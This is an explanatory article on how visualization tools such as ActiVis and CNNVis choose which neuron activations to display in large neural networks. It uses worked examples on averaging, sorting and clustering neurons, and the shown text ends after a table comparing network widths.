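# Displaying neuron activations in large neural networks: how visual tools decide what to show

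## Why a display of every neuron fails

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It is made of many small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are grouped into layers. The network computes all the neurons in a layer at the same step, and their activations are the input to the next layer.

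Developers look at activations because a wrong label doesn't show what caused the error. The activations behind it may show, for example, that the network treated a question about a number as a request for a description. Researchers have been building tools to draw activations since at least 2005. A tool can draw every activation in a small network but not in a large one, so the designer of a tool for large networks must choose a selection rule, which consists of a score for each neuron and a cut-off that together determine which neurons appear.

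### A matrix small enough to read

The simplest display of activations is a table. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) built one for engineers at Facebook, and in *ACTIVIS* they demonstrate it on 5,500 questions. Each question is an instance, or one item of data. It belongs to one of six classes, the labels that the network can assign, based on what it asks for, such as a location or a number.

In a hidden layer (one between input and output) with 100 neurons, every question produces 100 activations, and Kahng and colleagues point out that none of these numbers has a specific meaning by itself. A viewer learns something by comparing several lists of activations. Since 5,500 lists are too many to compare, the tool averages the activations over a subset, which is any group of instances the user chooses, by class or by some other property. Averaging is a form of aggregation, which replaces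 many activations with one summary; a maximum or a count would also work.

The result is an activation matrix with six rows, one per class, and 100 columns, one per neuron. Each of the 600 cells is a circle that gets darker as the average activation rises. If neuron 17 averaged 0.8 on location questions and at most 0.1 on the other five classes (invented numbers), its column would have one dark circle and five pale ones, and a viewer could find it in seconds. With circles 10 pixels across, the matrix measures 1,000 by 60 pixels, a thin strip on a laptop screen.

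### The same matrix for a large network

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier designed for a competition with 1,000 classes. The competition used a version of ImageNet with about 1.2 million labelled photographs.

In an image network, a channel is one learned filter, a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position of the image, which produces a grid of activations. Tools for image networks count a channel as one neuron and often reduce its grid to a single number, such as the largest value.

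Nine modules make up most of InceptionV1. Each runs filters of several sizes in parallel and stacks the outputs, so a module's width is the sum of their channels. For the first module, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels. The widths and grids below come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the last column gives their product.

| Layer | Grid | Channels | Activations for one image |
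|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 200,704 |
| 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 376,320 |
| 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| 4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| 4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 103,488 |
| 4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | 163,072 |
| 5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | 40,768 |
| 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Total | | 5,488 | 1,235,584 |

The nine main layers have 5,488 neurons. This count is low because it omits the earliest layers and the channels inside each module that narrow the data before the larger filters. A matrix with a column for each neuron and a row for each of 1,000 classes has 5,488,000 cells. A screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels has about 8.3 million pixels, or about 1.5 per cell.

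The matrix fits on the screen only by giving each cell a pixel and a half, which is too small for anyone to make out its shade of grey or tell which neuron and class it belongs to. At 10 by 10 pixels per cell, the size used in the small example, the screen holds 82,944 cells and the whole matrix needs 66 screens. This matrix is already heavily condensed, with one number per channel and one row per class. A matrix with a row for each photograph would have about 6.6 billion cells.

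Language models are even larger. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of three models from Meta. The one with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, each with 14,336 neurons in its feed-forward part (a wide block of neurons between two narrower ones), or 458,752 in total. The model computes an activation for every neuron at each token (a word or a piece of a word), so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 46 million activations. At the paper's average of 3.94 characters of English per token, that prompt is a short paragraph of about 390 characters. Showing these activations at one pixel each would take five and a half of those large screens. The largest of the three models, with 126 layers of 53,248 neurons, would need 81 screens for a prompt of the same length.

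### One node per neuron

Before networks grew this large, the obvious approach was to draw the whole network. In *Opening the Black Box*, Tzeng and Ma (2005) drew each neuron as a node and each weight as a line between two nodes. This worked well for their small examples. One network, which picked out brain tissue in an MRI scan, had 11 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, so 220 lines connected those two layers.

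Tzeng and Ma used the thickness of a line to show how much it mattered. A large weight into a hidden neuron has little effect if the weight out of that neuron is small, so they multiplied the two. A weight of 0.9 followed by one of 0.1 scores 0.09, whereas 0.4 followed by 0.5 scores 0.20 and gets the thicker line. They hid lines that fell below a threshold. In another network, they judged four hidden neurons unimportant from the size of their nodes. Removing these neurons reduced the computation needed for classification by 15% and changed the result by only about 0.5%.

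Tzeng and Ma then drew a spam filter with 82 inputs, one for each term in an email, and 100 hidden neurons, which required 8,200 lines between the two layers. They write that with more nodes and connections, the picture "becomes more cluttered and difficult to study". To address this, they added a separate panel that shows the input nodes in order of how often each term appeared in spam. The panel is much easier to read, and "free" and "need" stand out as large nodes. But it shows only the inputs, so anyone who wanted to know what the 100 hidden neurons were doing would still have to use the cluttered drawing.

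Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers doubles their nodes but quadruples the lines between them. In InceptionV1, connecting every pair of channels in neighbouring main layers would take about 3.1 million lines for 5,488 nodes. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), calls drawings with too many links "hairballs", because the crossings hide any pattern. A matrix has no lines to cross, but it can also get crowded. For example, Kahng and colleagues abandoned an early version of ActiVis that gave each operation in the network its own block of cells.

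### Four limits

A display of every neuron runs out of four things, including pixels, and each runs out at a different point.

Screen space is the easiest limit to calculate. If each cell is 10 by 10 pixels, a 3840 by 2160 screen has room for 384 columns and 216 rows.

Human attention is harder to quantify, but the number of possible comparisons gives some idea. Six rows make only 15 pairs, which a viewer can check one by one, but a thousand rows make 499,500. Columns are harder to compare because the neurons of a layer come in no meaningful order, so two that respond to the same thing may be hundreds of columns apart. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, a tool for exploring InceptionV1, note that inspecting explanations image by image gets tiresome after a handful of images. They add that modern networks often have hundreds of thousands of neurons and that showing all of them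 is ineffective.

Computing and storing every activation is a problem even before anything is displayed. At four bytes per number, storing one activation per channel for all of ImageNet takes about 26 gigabytes, while storing every position on every grid takes about 5.9 terabytes. Companies have even larger datasets. Kahng and colleagues report that training sets at Facebook often reach billions of rows, and that a model may have hundreds of operations whose outputs could be stored. Computing them all would take a lot of time and space, and most of it would be wasted because engineers tend to care about only a few.

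The number of classes also limits what a display can show, because viewers need a way to recognise each class. People can tell apart perhaps a dozen colours on a crowded plot, so colour works only for a small number of classes. Text labels can identify more, since 180 labels fit from the top of the screen to the bottom at 12 pixels high. Labels for 1,000 classes don't fit, and Summit puts its classes in a list that users scroll and search.

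Which limit comes first depends on what is growing.

| What grows | First limit | Where it bites |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a layer | Screen width | Past 384 columns; layer 5b of InceptionV1 has 1,024 |
| Layers | Attention | Each layer can have its own screen, but the user has to remember one while looking at another |
| Instances | Screen height; with averaged rows, computing and storage | Past 216 rows; 5,500 questions need over 25 screens |
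| Classes | Colours, then labels | Past about a dozen colours, then about 180 labels |

Neuron 17 in one layer has no special connection with neuron 17 in the next, so the matrices for two layers don't line up column by column. A user who wants to follow something through the network has to find it again in each layer. This is hard with three layers and nearly impossible with 32, regardless of screen size.

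Zooming eases the shortage of screen space but not the other problems. A user who zooms in on the InceptionV1 matrix until the cells are readable sees only 1.5% of it and has to compare that part with the rest from memory. A larger screen keeps more of the matrix in view, but even a wall of 66 screens would leave the viewer with 499,500 pairs of classes to compare, no more colours than before, and the same amount of computation to run.

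*Feature Visualization*, an online article about what image networks respond to, does show every channel in layers 3a to 5b of GoogLeNet in an appendix gallery. But the gallery has only a fixed picture for each channel, made to suggest what the channel detects. It has no rows for classes or instances, and visitors go through it one layer at a time. It works as a reference for readers who already know which channel to look up.

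Measurements of where displays break down are rare, but *HOLE* (2025), which presents a tool for viewing how a layer's activations cluster, reports some. Its summary views stayed readable at 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. The number of cells in its heatmap grows with the square of the number of data points, and the heatmap became too dense beyond roughly 500 points (250,000 cells). The size of the network made little difference to how crowded the views were, and the paper reports that they work for layers of up to at least 1,408 neurons. This suggests that a display that summarises can handle more classes than the arithmetic about colours and labels implies, although the user no longer sees individual neurons.

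### Showing something other than every neuron

A common alternative is projection, which treats the 100 activations of a question as the coordinates of a point in 100-dimensional space and places the points on a flat map so that similar ones tend to lie close together. Two widely used methods are t-SNE and UMAP. All 5,500 questions fit on one map as dots, and a cluster of one colour suggests that the layer separates that class from the others. But the map has no columns for individual neurons, so the user can't see which ones are responsible. Maps also get crowded, and Hohman and colleagues warned in their 2018 survey that projections stop being usable beyond a certain number of points. They also warned that t-SNE can give different pictures when the user changes its settings.

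Another approach still shows individual neurons but leaves most of them out, which requires a way to tell which ones matter. High activation is not a reliable guide because a neuron's output can fade to nothing in the next layer, as Tzeng and Ma found with weights. Attribution estimates how much a neuron contributed to a particular output. Ablation is a more direct check, in which a researcher switches the neuron off or fixes its value and looks at how the output changes.

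Even a neuron worth displaying may be hard to interpret. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so a dark cell in its column could mean any of them. In an article from UC Santa Barbara, the scholar Offert writes that the higher levels of image networks often represent such mixtures, and suggests that a single neuron may be the wrong unit to study. One response is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active items from a long learned list. Each item, called a feature, is meant to stand for one concept. Features may be easier to name than neurons, but there are no fewer of them. *ConceptViz* (2025) tests a tool for exploring features in language models on SAEs with 16,384 features per layer. Across 32 layers that would be 524,288 features, more than the 458,752 neurons of the smallest Llama 3 model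 above. Only a few features are active at once, however, so a display has fewer to show at any moment.

### What surveys of the field report

In 2018 Hohman and colleagues listed scalability among the open problems in visualizing neural networks. They distinguished problems of visual scalability, where displays became unreadable with millions of parameters or too many points, from problems of system scalability, where tools could not handle the best models of the day without slowing users down. They thought methods from other branches of visualization, where people had long worked with large tables, might carry over.

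La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 60 papers in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*. They observe that methods based on activations usually start from particular inputs, because analyzing the whole network is often prohibitive with so many neurons.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) calls scalability "arguably the most significant barrier". Researchers have done their most detailed analyses on small models with a few layers. According to the review, the same manual work on the largest models is beyond both computers and human understanding.

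Many researchers who visualize large datasets still consider scalability important, even if it is no longer the first challenge they name. *Visual Analytics Challenges and Trends in the Age of AI* (2025) reports a survey of these researchers, whose community had ranked scalability and efficiency as its top challenge in 2020. When asked four years later to name current challenges, no participant mentioned it, and they named newer topics such as language models, fairness and explanations. But in answer to a separate question, at least half agreed that each of the 2020 challenges was still important. People asked about current challenges probably name what is new. The respondents also work on data of all kinds, and most of them may never have tried to draw a neural network.

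Progress on scalability can also be hard to judge because improvements often move computation from one stage to another without removing it, as *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) notes. The paper asks anyone who claims a system scales to specify which computations happen in advance. The 600-cell matrix, for example, appears at once when an engineer opens it because the network has already processed all 5,500 questions.

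## ActiVis: choose a layer, average the data, sort the neurons

The matrix of 5,500 questions comes from ActiVis, a tool that runs on FBLearner Flow, the platform where Facebook's staff train their models. Kahng and colleagues started the project in April 2016. Over twelve months of design work, they met with more than 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists to learn how they examined their models.

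Staff did this in two ways. Some followed a single instance through the model, often one from their own collection of test cases, whose correct label they already knew. This works well when the instance is a sentence, which anyone can read, but badly when it is thousands of numbers about a user. Others compared subsets, such as articles on different topics or from different dates. The two methods complement each other, so the designers wanted one display that supported both.

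### Two abandoned versions

Version 1 drew every layer at once, with a group of columns for each. It showed the average for a subset as a dot and the activation for a single instance as the cell's background colour. A cell can have only one background colour, so users could look at only one instance at a time. An engineer who wanted to compare "I need a ride" with "Let's take a cab" had to remember the activations for the first while looking at the second.

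Version 2 gave instances and subsets the same kind of row, so users could put as many as they liked next to each other. But it also gave a separate block of cells to every operator, meaning each step of the computation, such as a matrix multiplication. Some models at Facebook had close to a hundred operators. With six rows and 100 neurons per block, a hundred operators would need 60,000 cells, 100 times as many as the question matrix. Users found the display overwhelming, and some engineers doubted that it would work for other models.

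The final design keeps the rows of version 2 but moves the model's structure into a separate drawing and shows activations only for the layers a user selects.

### Choosing a layer

A user starts from a graph of the model, which runs from the input on the left to the output on the right. Dark rectangles represent operators, and circles represent the data passed between them. The graph often has more than 100 nodes, so users zoom and pan. Clicking a circle opens that layer's activation matrix below the graph, and clicking another circle adds a second matrix for comparison. Kahng and colleagues show three layers of the question classifier this way, and the six classes separate more clearly in the layers closer to the output.

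To save storage, the platform computes activations in advance only for layers the developer selects. To use ActiVis, a developer adds three function calls to the model's code and lists these layers in the first call. If a model has 100 layers of equal size and the developer lists three, this cuts storage by 97%. Users can request other layers later through the platform.

This saves a lot of work, but someone has to know which layers matter before seeing any of them. In practice, people rely on habit. The staff who advised on the design usually wanted the last hidden layer. Susan, an imaginary user in Kahng and colleagues' example analysis of the question data, also picks that layer because, in her experience, a model's performance depends strongly on it.

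Some evidence goes against this habit. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites similar results for image and video models.

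I would not apply these results directly to Facebook's classifiers, however.

The models in these studies were mostly trained on a different task from the ones in the tests, such as predicting the next word, and their last layers specialise in that training task. A question classifier, by contrast, is trained on the task its developers care about, and its output depends directly on the last hidden layer. If two classes overlap there, the network will have trouble telling them apart. But the last layer can't show where the overlap began. Two networks may look the same at the end even if one mixes up the classes in its third layer and the other in its ninth, which need different repairs.

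### Averaging the data

Each row of the matrix represents an instance or a subset. ActiVis creates one subset per class by default. Users can define others by almost any property, including words in the text, numerical attributes (such as age over 20), the predicted label and the output score. For images, a developer can run a separate object-recognition program and use its results to define a subset such as "images that contain dogs".

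The tool then averages each neuron's activation over the instances in each subset. Suppose there are three instances and two neurons. Subset P contains instances 1 and 2, and subset Q contains instances 2 and 3.

| Instance | In P | In Q | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The two columns of ones and zeros form a matrix S, and the two columns of activations form a matrix A. Multiplying the transpose of S (S with its rows and columns swapped) by A adds up the activations in each subset:

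- P: (4 + 2, 0 + 2) = (6, 2)
- Q: (2 + 0, 2 + 6) = (2, 8)

Each subset has two members, so dividing by two gives the rows (3, 1) and (1, 4). Instance 2 counts in both because subsets can overlap.

The time this calculation takes grows linearly with the number of instances, so twice as many instances take twice as long. Each instance needs at most one multiplication per neuron for each subset. With six classes and 100 neurons, that is at most 600 multiplications per question, or 3.3 million for all 5,500 questions. A method that compared every question with every other would take four times as long if the dataset doubled. The computer also doesn't need to store the individual activations for this step, since it can add each instance's activations to a running total.

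Kahng and colleagues report that the calculation takes about as long as testing the model on the same data. They tried ActiVis on many datasets, including one with 5 million training instances, and write that it can handle the billions of rows the platform supports. The matrix stays the same size no matter how many instances go into it. Defining a new subset is slower because the tool has to load the dataset into memory and check which instances qualify. The designers did not make this a priority, since users often knew in advance which subsets they wanted.

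### What an average hides

A neuron that outputs 5 for every instance in a subset gets the same shade of grey as one that outputs 0 for half of the instances and 10 for the other half, because both have a mean of 5.

Susan notices that the network labels many number questions as requests for a description, and that these often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She makes a subset of all questions that begin this way. Its row shows no clear pattern, which suggests to her that the network may not have learned to tell the different kinds of "What is" question apart. She then trains new models that take longer runs of words into account.

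The row is weak evidence for Susan's conclusion, though she may be right. A network could separate the two kinds of question perfectly, with activations of (10, 0) for number questions and (0, 10) for descriptions, and still average (5, 5) over a subset with equal numbers of each. A network that doesn't separate them at all, and outputs (5, 5) for every question, would produce the same row. Susan could find out which network she has by splitting the subset by true class. The two resulting rows would be very different for the first network and identical for the second.

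Averages are less likely to mislead when a subset contains only one kind of input. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded activations in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, for texts with known labels, such as sport or business news. Within one class, a neuron's activations usually followed a bell curve, with most values close to the mean. For the neurons that responded most strongly, the curves for different classes had different means and overlapped little. The mean therefore describes a single class well, but for a subset that mixes two classes, it can fall between their curves, at a value the neuron rarely outputs.

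These results come from a part of the model where activations can be negative, but many networks set negative values to zero. A neuron that outputs zero most of the time can't follow a bell curve, so its mean is less informative, even within one class.

One researcher at Facebook asked for more detail about each neuron than the average. The designers first tried adding statistics such as the variance, which measures how widely the values spread, and a plot of each neuron's distribution. Either would show the split between 0 and 10. But other researchers warned that these summaries could also mislead, because they describe one neuron at a time and can miss patterns across several.

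For example, two neurons might have activations of (0, 0) for half the instances in one subset and (10, 10) for the other half. In a second subset, a quarter of the instances might have each of (0, 0), (0, 10), (10, 0) and (10, 10). Each neuron has the same distribution in both subsets, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, but the first subset contains two groups of instances and the second contains four.

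### A map beside the matrix

In response to this objection, the designers added a t-SNE map next to the matrix. Each dot is an instance, coloured by its true class. Hovering over a row of the matrix highlights the members of that subset on the map, so a user can see whether they form one group or several. Clicking a dot adds that instance to the matrix as a new row.

The map can reveal confusion between classes that is hard to see in the matrix. In Susan's analysis, the six classes overlap on the map, although their rows in the matrix look different enough to suggest that the network classifies well. Averaging can explain the discrepancy. If a neuron outputs 10 for 80% of number questions and 0 for the 20% that the network gets wrong, its average is 8 and its circle in the matrix is still dark.

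A t-SNE map can show clearly separate clusters even when the clusters in the data are barely separate, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. This happens because t-SNE gives the same result if you add a constant to every squared distance between points. Suppose the squared distance is 1 within a cluster and 100 between clusters, so that points in different clusters are ten times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 10,000 to both gives 10,001 and 10,100. Points in different clusters are then only about 0.5% further apart, but the map doesn't change.

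Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. Someone looking for errors could therefore miss the strangest instances because they appear among ordinary ones.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts also commonly misread t-SNE maps by treating the distance between two clusters as meaningful, although t-SNE doesn't preserve it. An ActiVis user can at least check a suspicious cluster by adding a few of its members to the matrix and comparing their actual activations.

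### Sorting the neurons

ActiVis also lets the user pick a class and sort the columns of the matrix by each neuron's average activation for that class, from strongest to weakest. Here is an invented example with four neurons, sorted by the location class.

| Row | Neuron 4 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location questions | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Number questions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
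| One new question | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The location row now fades from left to right. The new question's row fades in much the same way, while the number row doesn't, so the new question's activations resemble those of a location question. With 100 neurons, this resemblance is far easier to see in the sorted order than in the original one. Kahng and colleagues give a real example in which two questions stand out as similar to the location class only after sorting.

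In a wide layer, sorting affects which neurons a user sees, even though it doesn't remove any. In layer 5b of InceptionV1, for example, only 384 of the 1,024 neurons fit across a large screen. Sorting by average activation then in effect selects which neurons appear, with the edge of the screen as the cut-off.

The score can rank a neuron highly even if it doesn't help distinguish the two classes. In the table, neuron 4 comes first, but it is just as active for number questions. Neuron 2 does distinguish the classes, and it would come first if the tool sorted by the difference between the two averages. Real networks have many neurons like neuron 4. Haider and colleagues found that the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 that responded most strongly to positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with the 30% that responded most strongly to negative ones.

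Neurons can also differ in scale. In *Neural Activation Patterns*, a method for grouping inputs by their activations, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) point out that one neuron may range from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, and that the next layer's weights can compensate for the difference. Sorting by raw averages favours the second neuron regardless of what it does, so they divide each neuron's activations by its largest absolute value before comparing neurons.

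A more recent tool, *VisualScratchpad* (2026), displays features from a sparse autoencoder as the columns of a heatmap. It rescales each column because the raw values are hard to read, and it places columns with similar patterns next to each other (CNNVis, an earlier tool, also groups neurons). It also removes the top 2% of features by average activation and by how often they are active, treating them as noise, whereas sorting by average activation would tend to put them first.

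### What three users found

Besides the matrix and the map, ActiVis has a panel that shows individual instances as small squares. Each row holds one true class, with correct predictions on the left and errors on the right. The border colour shows the predicted class, which is how Susan notices that the model labelled many number questions as descriptions.

The panel shows a sample of around 1,000 instances by default, because billions of squares would be useless. A random sample of that size has only about a 10% chance of including an error that affects one instance in 10,000, so users can add instances of their own, such as their test cases. The panel then includes the problems they already know about, but it can still miss rare problems that nobody has thought of.

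Kahng and colleagues held a 60-minute session with each of three Facebook employees, whom they call Bob, Dave and Carol, to see how the tool worked in practice. The participants answered some questions about their work, got an introduction to the tool, and then explored their own text models and data while thinking aloud.

Bob, a software engineer, was working on models that detect a person's intent, such as needing transport. He began with the graph and found where his model used padding (filler that brings inputs to the same length). Then he opened the output of a convolution layer and saw that some words produced strong activations, while others he had expected to matter produced weak ones. This gave him an idea of which words might be useful for classification.

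Dave, a newer engineer who mainly prepared training data for similar models, had his own test cases, as Bob did. Both liked being able to compare the activations for these cases with those for other instances in the positive and negative classes.

Carol, a data scientist, added many different instances to the matrix. Some had similar activations even though their texts seemed very different. She also noticed that some neurons never fired. She decided to change the training settings because she suspected this would improve the model.

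The sessions show that people who know their models can find things in ActiVis that they want to follow up, but not that the tool leads to better models. Kahng and colleagues didn't compare ActiVis with another tool or report what happened after Carol changed her settings. They do describe a fictional user, Alice, based on conversations with staff, who finds inactive neurons, trains new models with fewer neurons and gets better results. They planned a longer study of how ActiVis affects the way people train models.

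Carol's silent neurons may be useless, or the instances she chose may not have contained what those neurons respond to. If a neuron fires for one instance in 1,000, there is a 98% chance that it stays silent for all of 20 randomly chosen instances. Averaging can also hide a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron outputs 10 for 50 of the 5,500 questions and 0 for the rest, its overall average is 0.09, which looks almost the same as zero.

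The same doubt remains with far more data. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through the OPT family of language models. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, the largest they tested, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. They could not rule out that these neurons respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. All the silent neurons were in the first half of the network, so a user who opened only the last hidden layer would have found none.

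### Asking the tool to suggest subsets

ActiVis shows what a user asks to see, and users can define subsets in many ways. If a user can require, exclude or ignore each of 20 yes-or-no properties, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. One of the engineers suggested that the tool could propose interesting subsets. For text, these might be phrases whose activations are unusually similar to, or different from, those of a given class. Kahng and colleagues left this for future work.

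Bäuerle and colleagues later built something close to it, and they contrast their automatic method with the manual selection in ActiVis. They run a set of images through a network, summarize each channel, for example by its mean, rescale the channels, and use an algorithm to cluster images with similar activations. The algorithm doesn't need labels or a fixed number of clusters. For large image networks, it took about an hour per layer on 1% of ImageNet's training images.

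In an early layer of one network, the method found images with artificial white backgrounds, a subset that few people would think to define. The grouping depended on how the method summarized each channel. With the maximum, these images were grouped with others that merely contained white areas. The mean separated them but split them into three groups, and the mean combined with the standard deviation put most of them into one group. A measure of spread can therefore help, but this one describes variation across positions in one image, whereas Facebook's researchers objected to measures of variation across instances.

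Automatic grouping can't find a concept that is missing from the data, and Bäuerle and colleagues note that different samples can produce different groups. Early layers also produced fewer groups, which were harder to interpret. Someone still has to work out what the members of each group have in common.

Some newer tools help with that last step. *VISLIX* (2025) finds groups of images on which a vision model makes errors and uses a language model to give each group three keywords. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) instead proposes subgroups defined by explicit rules, and the user changes the ranking to suit the question, for example by giving more weight to error rate or size. In sessions with 13 data scientists, participants especially valued discovering that a variable mattered when they had not expected it to. However, Divisi works best on tables whose columns already have a clear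 meaning, which neurons lack.

Tools for language models still often depend on the user to know where to look. *DECODE* (2026) observes that recent tools start from a prompt or concept the user supplies, which works well for a targeted search but is unsuited to finding problems nobody knows about.

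## CNNVis: group similar layers and neurons

ActiVis shows every neuron in the layers a user picks, which suits people who already know where to look. CNNVis, a tool from Tsinghua University, starts from the whole network and shrinks it by grouping neighbouring layers, then neurons with similar activations. It draws a few members of each group. In *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) describe designing it over twelve months with six deep learning researchers, who wanted to see what each neuron does for different classes and how neurons in one layer feed the next.

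The result is a graph like Tzeng and Ma's, with layers in order and lines between them, except that each node is a cluster of neurons.

### From layers to clusters

Image networks usually contain pooling steps, which shrink each channel's grid of activations, for example by keeping only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block. CNNVis splits the network's layers into groups at these steps and shows one representative layer from each group. The main network in the case studies has ten convolutional layers in groups of two, two, three and three, so CNNVis initially shows four of them. Users can expand a group to see its other layers.

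Liu and colleagues used the pooling steps to group layers. These steps are easy to find, but they mark where the grid changes size, which may not be where the layers start to do something different. Liu and colleagues also mention an alternative, which is to merge two neighbouring layers if the variance of their activations is similar.

Within a layer, CNNVis describes each neuron by its mean activation on each class. With ten classes, this gives a list of ten numbers per neuron, the same as one column of an ActiVis matrix with a row for each class. Liu and colleagues assume that neurons with similar lists have similar roles, and cluster the lists with one of two standard methods.

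K-Means needs the number of clusters in advance. It places that many centres, assigns each neuron to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. MeanShift finds the number itself by moving each point towards the densest region nearby and grouping the points that end up in the same place.

Here is an invented example with four neurons and three classes.

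| Neuron | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 9 |

The distance between two neurons is the square root of the summed squared differences. A and B are √(1 + 1 + 0) = 1.4 apart, so they form one group. D is 9.1 from A, 9.3 from B and 8.1 from C, so it joins C.

The centre of the second group is (4, 0.5, 9). A viewer would conclude that its neurons respond strongly to class 3 and moderately to class 1, which describes neither member. The problem gets worse in a larger group, because CNNVis shows only a few representative neurons close to the centre. If the group had nine neurons like C and one like D, the centre would be (0.8, 0.9, 9), and D would be the farthest member from it. The display would probably leave D out, and the viewer couldn't tell that a neuron in this group responds to class 1 as strongly as A does.

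A third cluster would put D in its own group, but a real layer has hundreds of neurons with many combinations of responses. K-Means can also produce different groups depending on where the centres start. In this example, grouping A, B and D together and leaving C alone is also stable, although the neurons are farther from their centres overall.

Liu and colleagues expected errors of this kind and let users drag a neuron from one cluster to another. One expert moved a neuron that detects a patch of colour out of a cluster of neurons that detect stripes.

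### Layouts with limits of their own

Each cluster appears as a large rectangle with two views. The first shows what its neurons respond to. CNNVis runs many small pieces of images through the network, finds the five that activate each neuron most, and displays the top one. More important neurons get larger pictures, and the user can define importance as average activation, maximum activation or contribution to the final result.

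Pictures of different sizes don't fit neatly into a grid, so the tool has to pack them into the smallest possible rectangle. A cluster may contain hundreds of pictures. The best exact algorithm at the time could pack 15 rectangles in less than 0.1 seconds but took more than an hour to pack 25.

CNNVis avoids this by splitting the cluster repeatedly until each piece has few enough neurons, giving each piece its own area of the rectangle, and running the exact algorithm inside each area. By the timing above, a hundred pictures in seven groups of at most 15 would take under a second. Liu (2018), in *Visual Analytics of Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same tool, calls this an approximate solution. Each piece is packed as tightly as possible, but the whole may contain more empty space than the best layout.

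The second view is an activation matrix with a row for each neuron in the cluster and a column for each class. The experts liked an early version but couldn't see patterns within a cluster because similar neurons were scattered among the rows. Whereas ActiVis sorts neurons by their activation for one class, CNNVis searches for the row order that makes neighbouring rows most similar across all classes. It measures this by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of non-negative activations have the same proportions and 0 if they share no active class.

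For the four neurons above, the best order is B, A, D, C, with similarities of 0.99, 0.66 and 0.74 between neighbours. D sits between the two groups, which shows its double role more clearly than clustering did. But CNNVis reorders rows only within a cluster, so D would never appear next to A. It keeps the same column order everywhere so users can compare clusters.

Finding the best order is a version of the travelling salesman problem, with neurons as cities and more similar neurons closer together. The Held-Karp algorithm solves it exactly in a number of steps proportional to 2ᴺ × N² for N neurons. That is about 100,000 steps for 10 neurons, 419 million for 20 and 10³⁴ for 100. CNNVis again splits a large cluster into smaller ones, runs the exact algorithm on each and merges the results into one order. Ten groups of ten neurons need about a million steps plus the merging, but two similar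 neurons may end up far apart if the split puts them in different groups.

### Bundling the connections

Clustering reduces the number of lines between layers, but a large network still has too many to draw separately. Liu and colleagues first tried two methods that bundle lines by their position on the screen. The experts found the picture tidier but no more useful, since a bundle could mix strong and weak connections. They cared most about large weights, positive or negative, because those have the greatest effect on the next layer.

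The final method starts by separately averaging the positive and negative weights between each pair of clusters. If four connections have weights of 0.8, 0.6, −0.7 and −0.7, a single average would be zero, as if the clusters weren't connected. Separate averages of 0.7 and −0.7 keep both effects visible.

CNNVis then finds the strongest average and collects all the others of the same sign that are within a set tolerance of it. Among these, it looks for a set of input clusters that all connect to the same set of output clusters, and draws their connections as one bundle through a small rectangle between the layers. Three input clusters that each connect to four output clusters need 12 lines if drawn separately, but only seven if the lines meet at a rectangle. The tool removes the bundled connections and repeats the search until the strongest remaining one falls below a threshold chosen by the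 user. Weaker connections stay hidden unless the user asks for them.

### Two diagnoses by experts

The case studies use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small images in ten classes, such as trucks and birds. The main network misclassified 11.33% of the test images. One expert compared it with versions of different widths.

| Width | Test error | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12.33% | 0.04 | 0.51 |
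| 2 times | 11.47% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Original | 11.33% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Half | 12.61% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Quarter | 17.39% | 0.65 | 0.53 |

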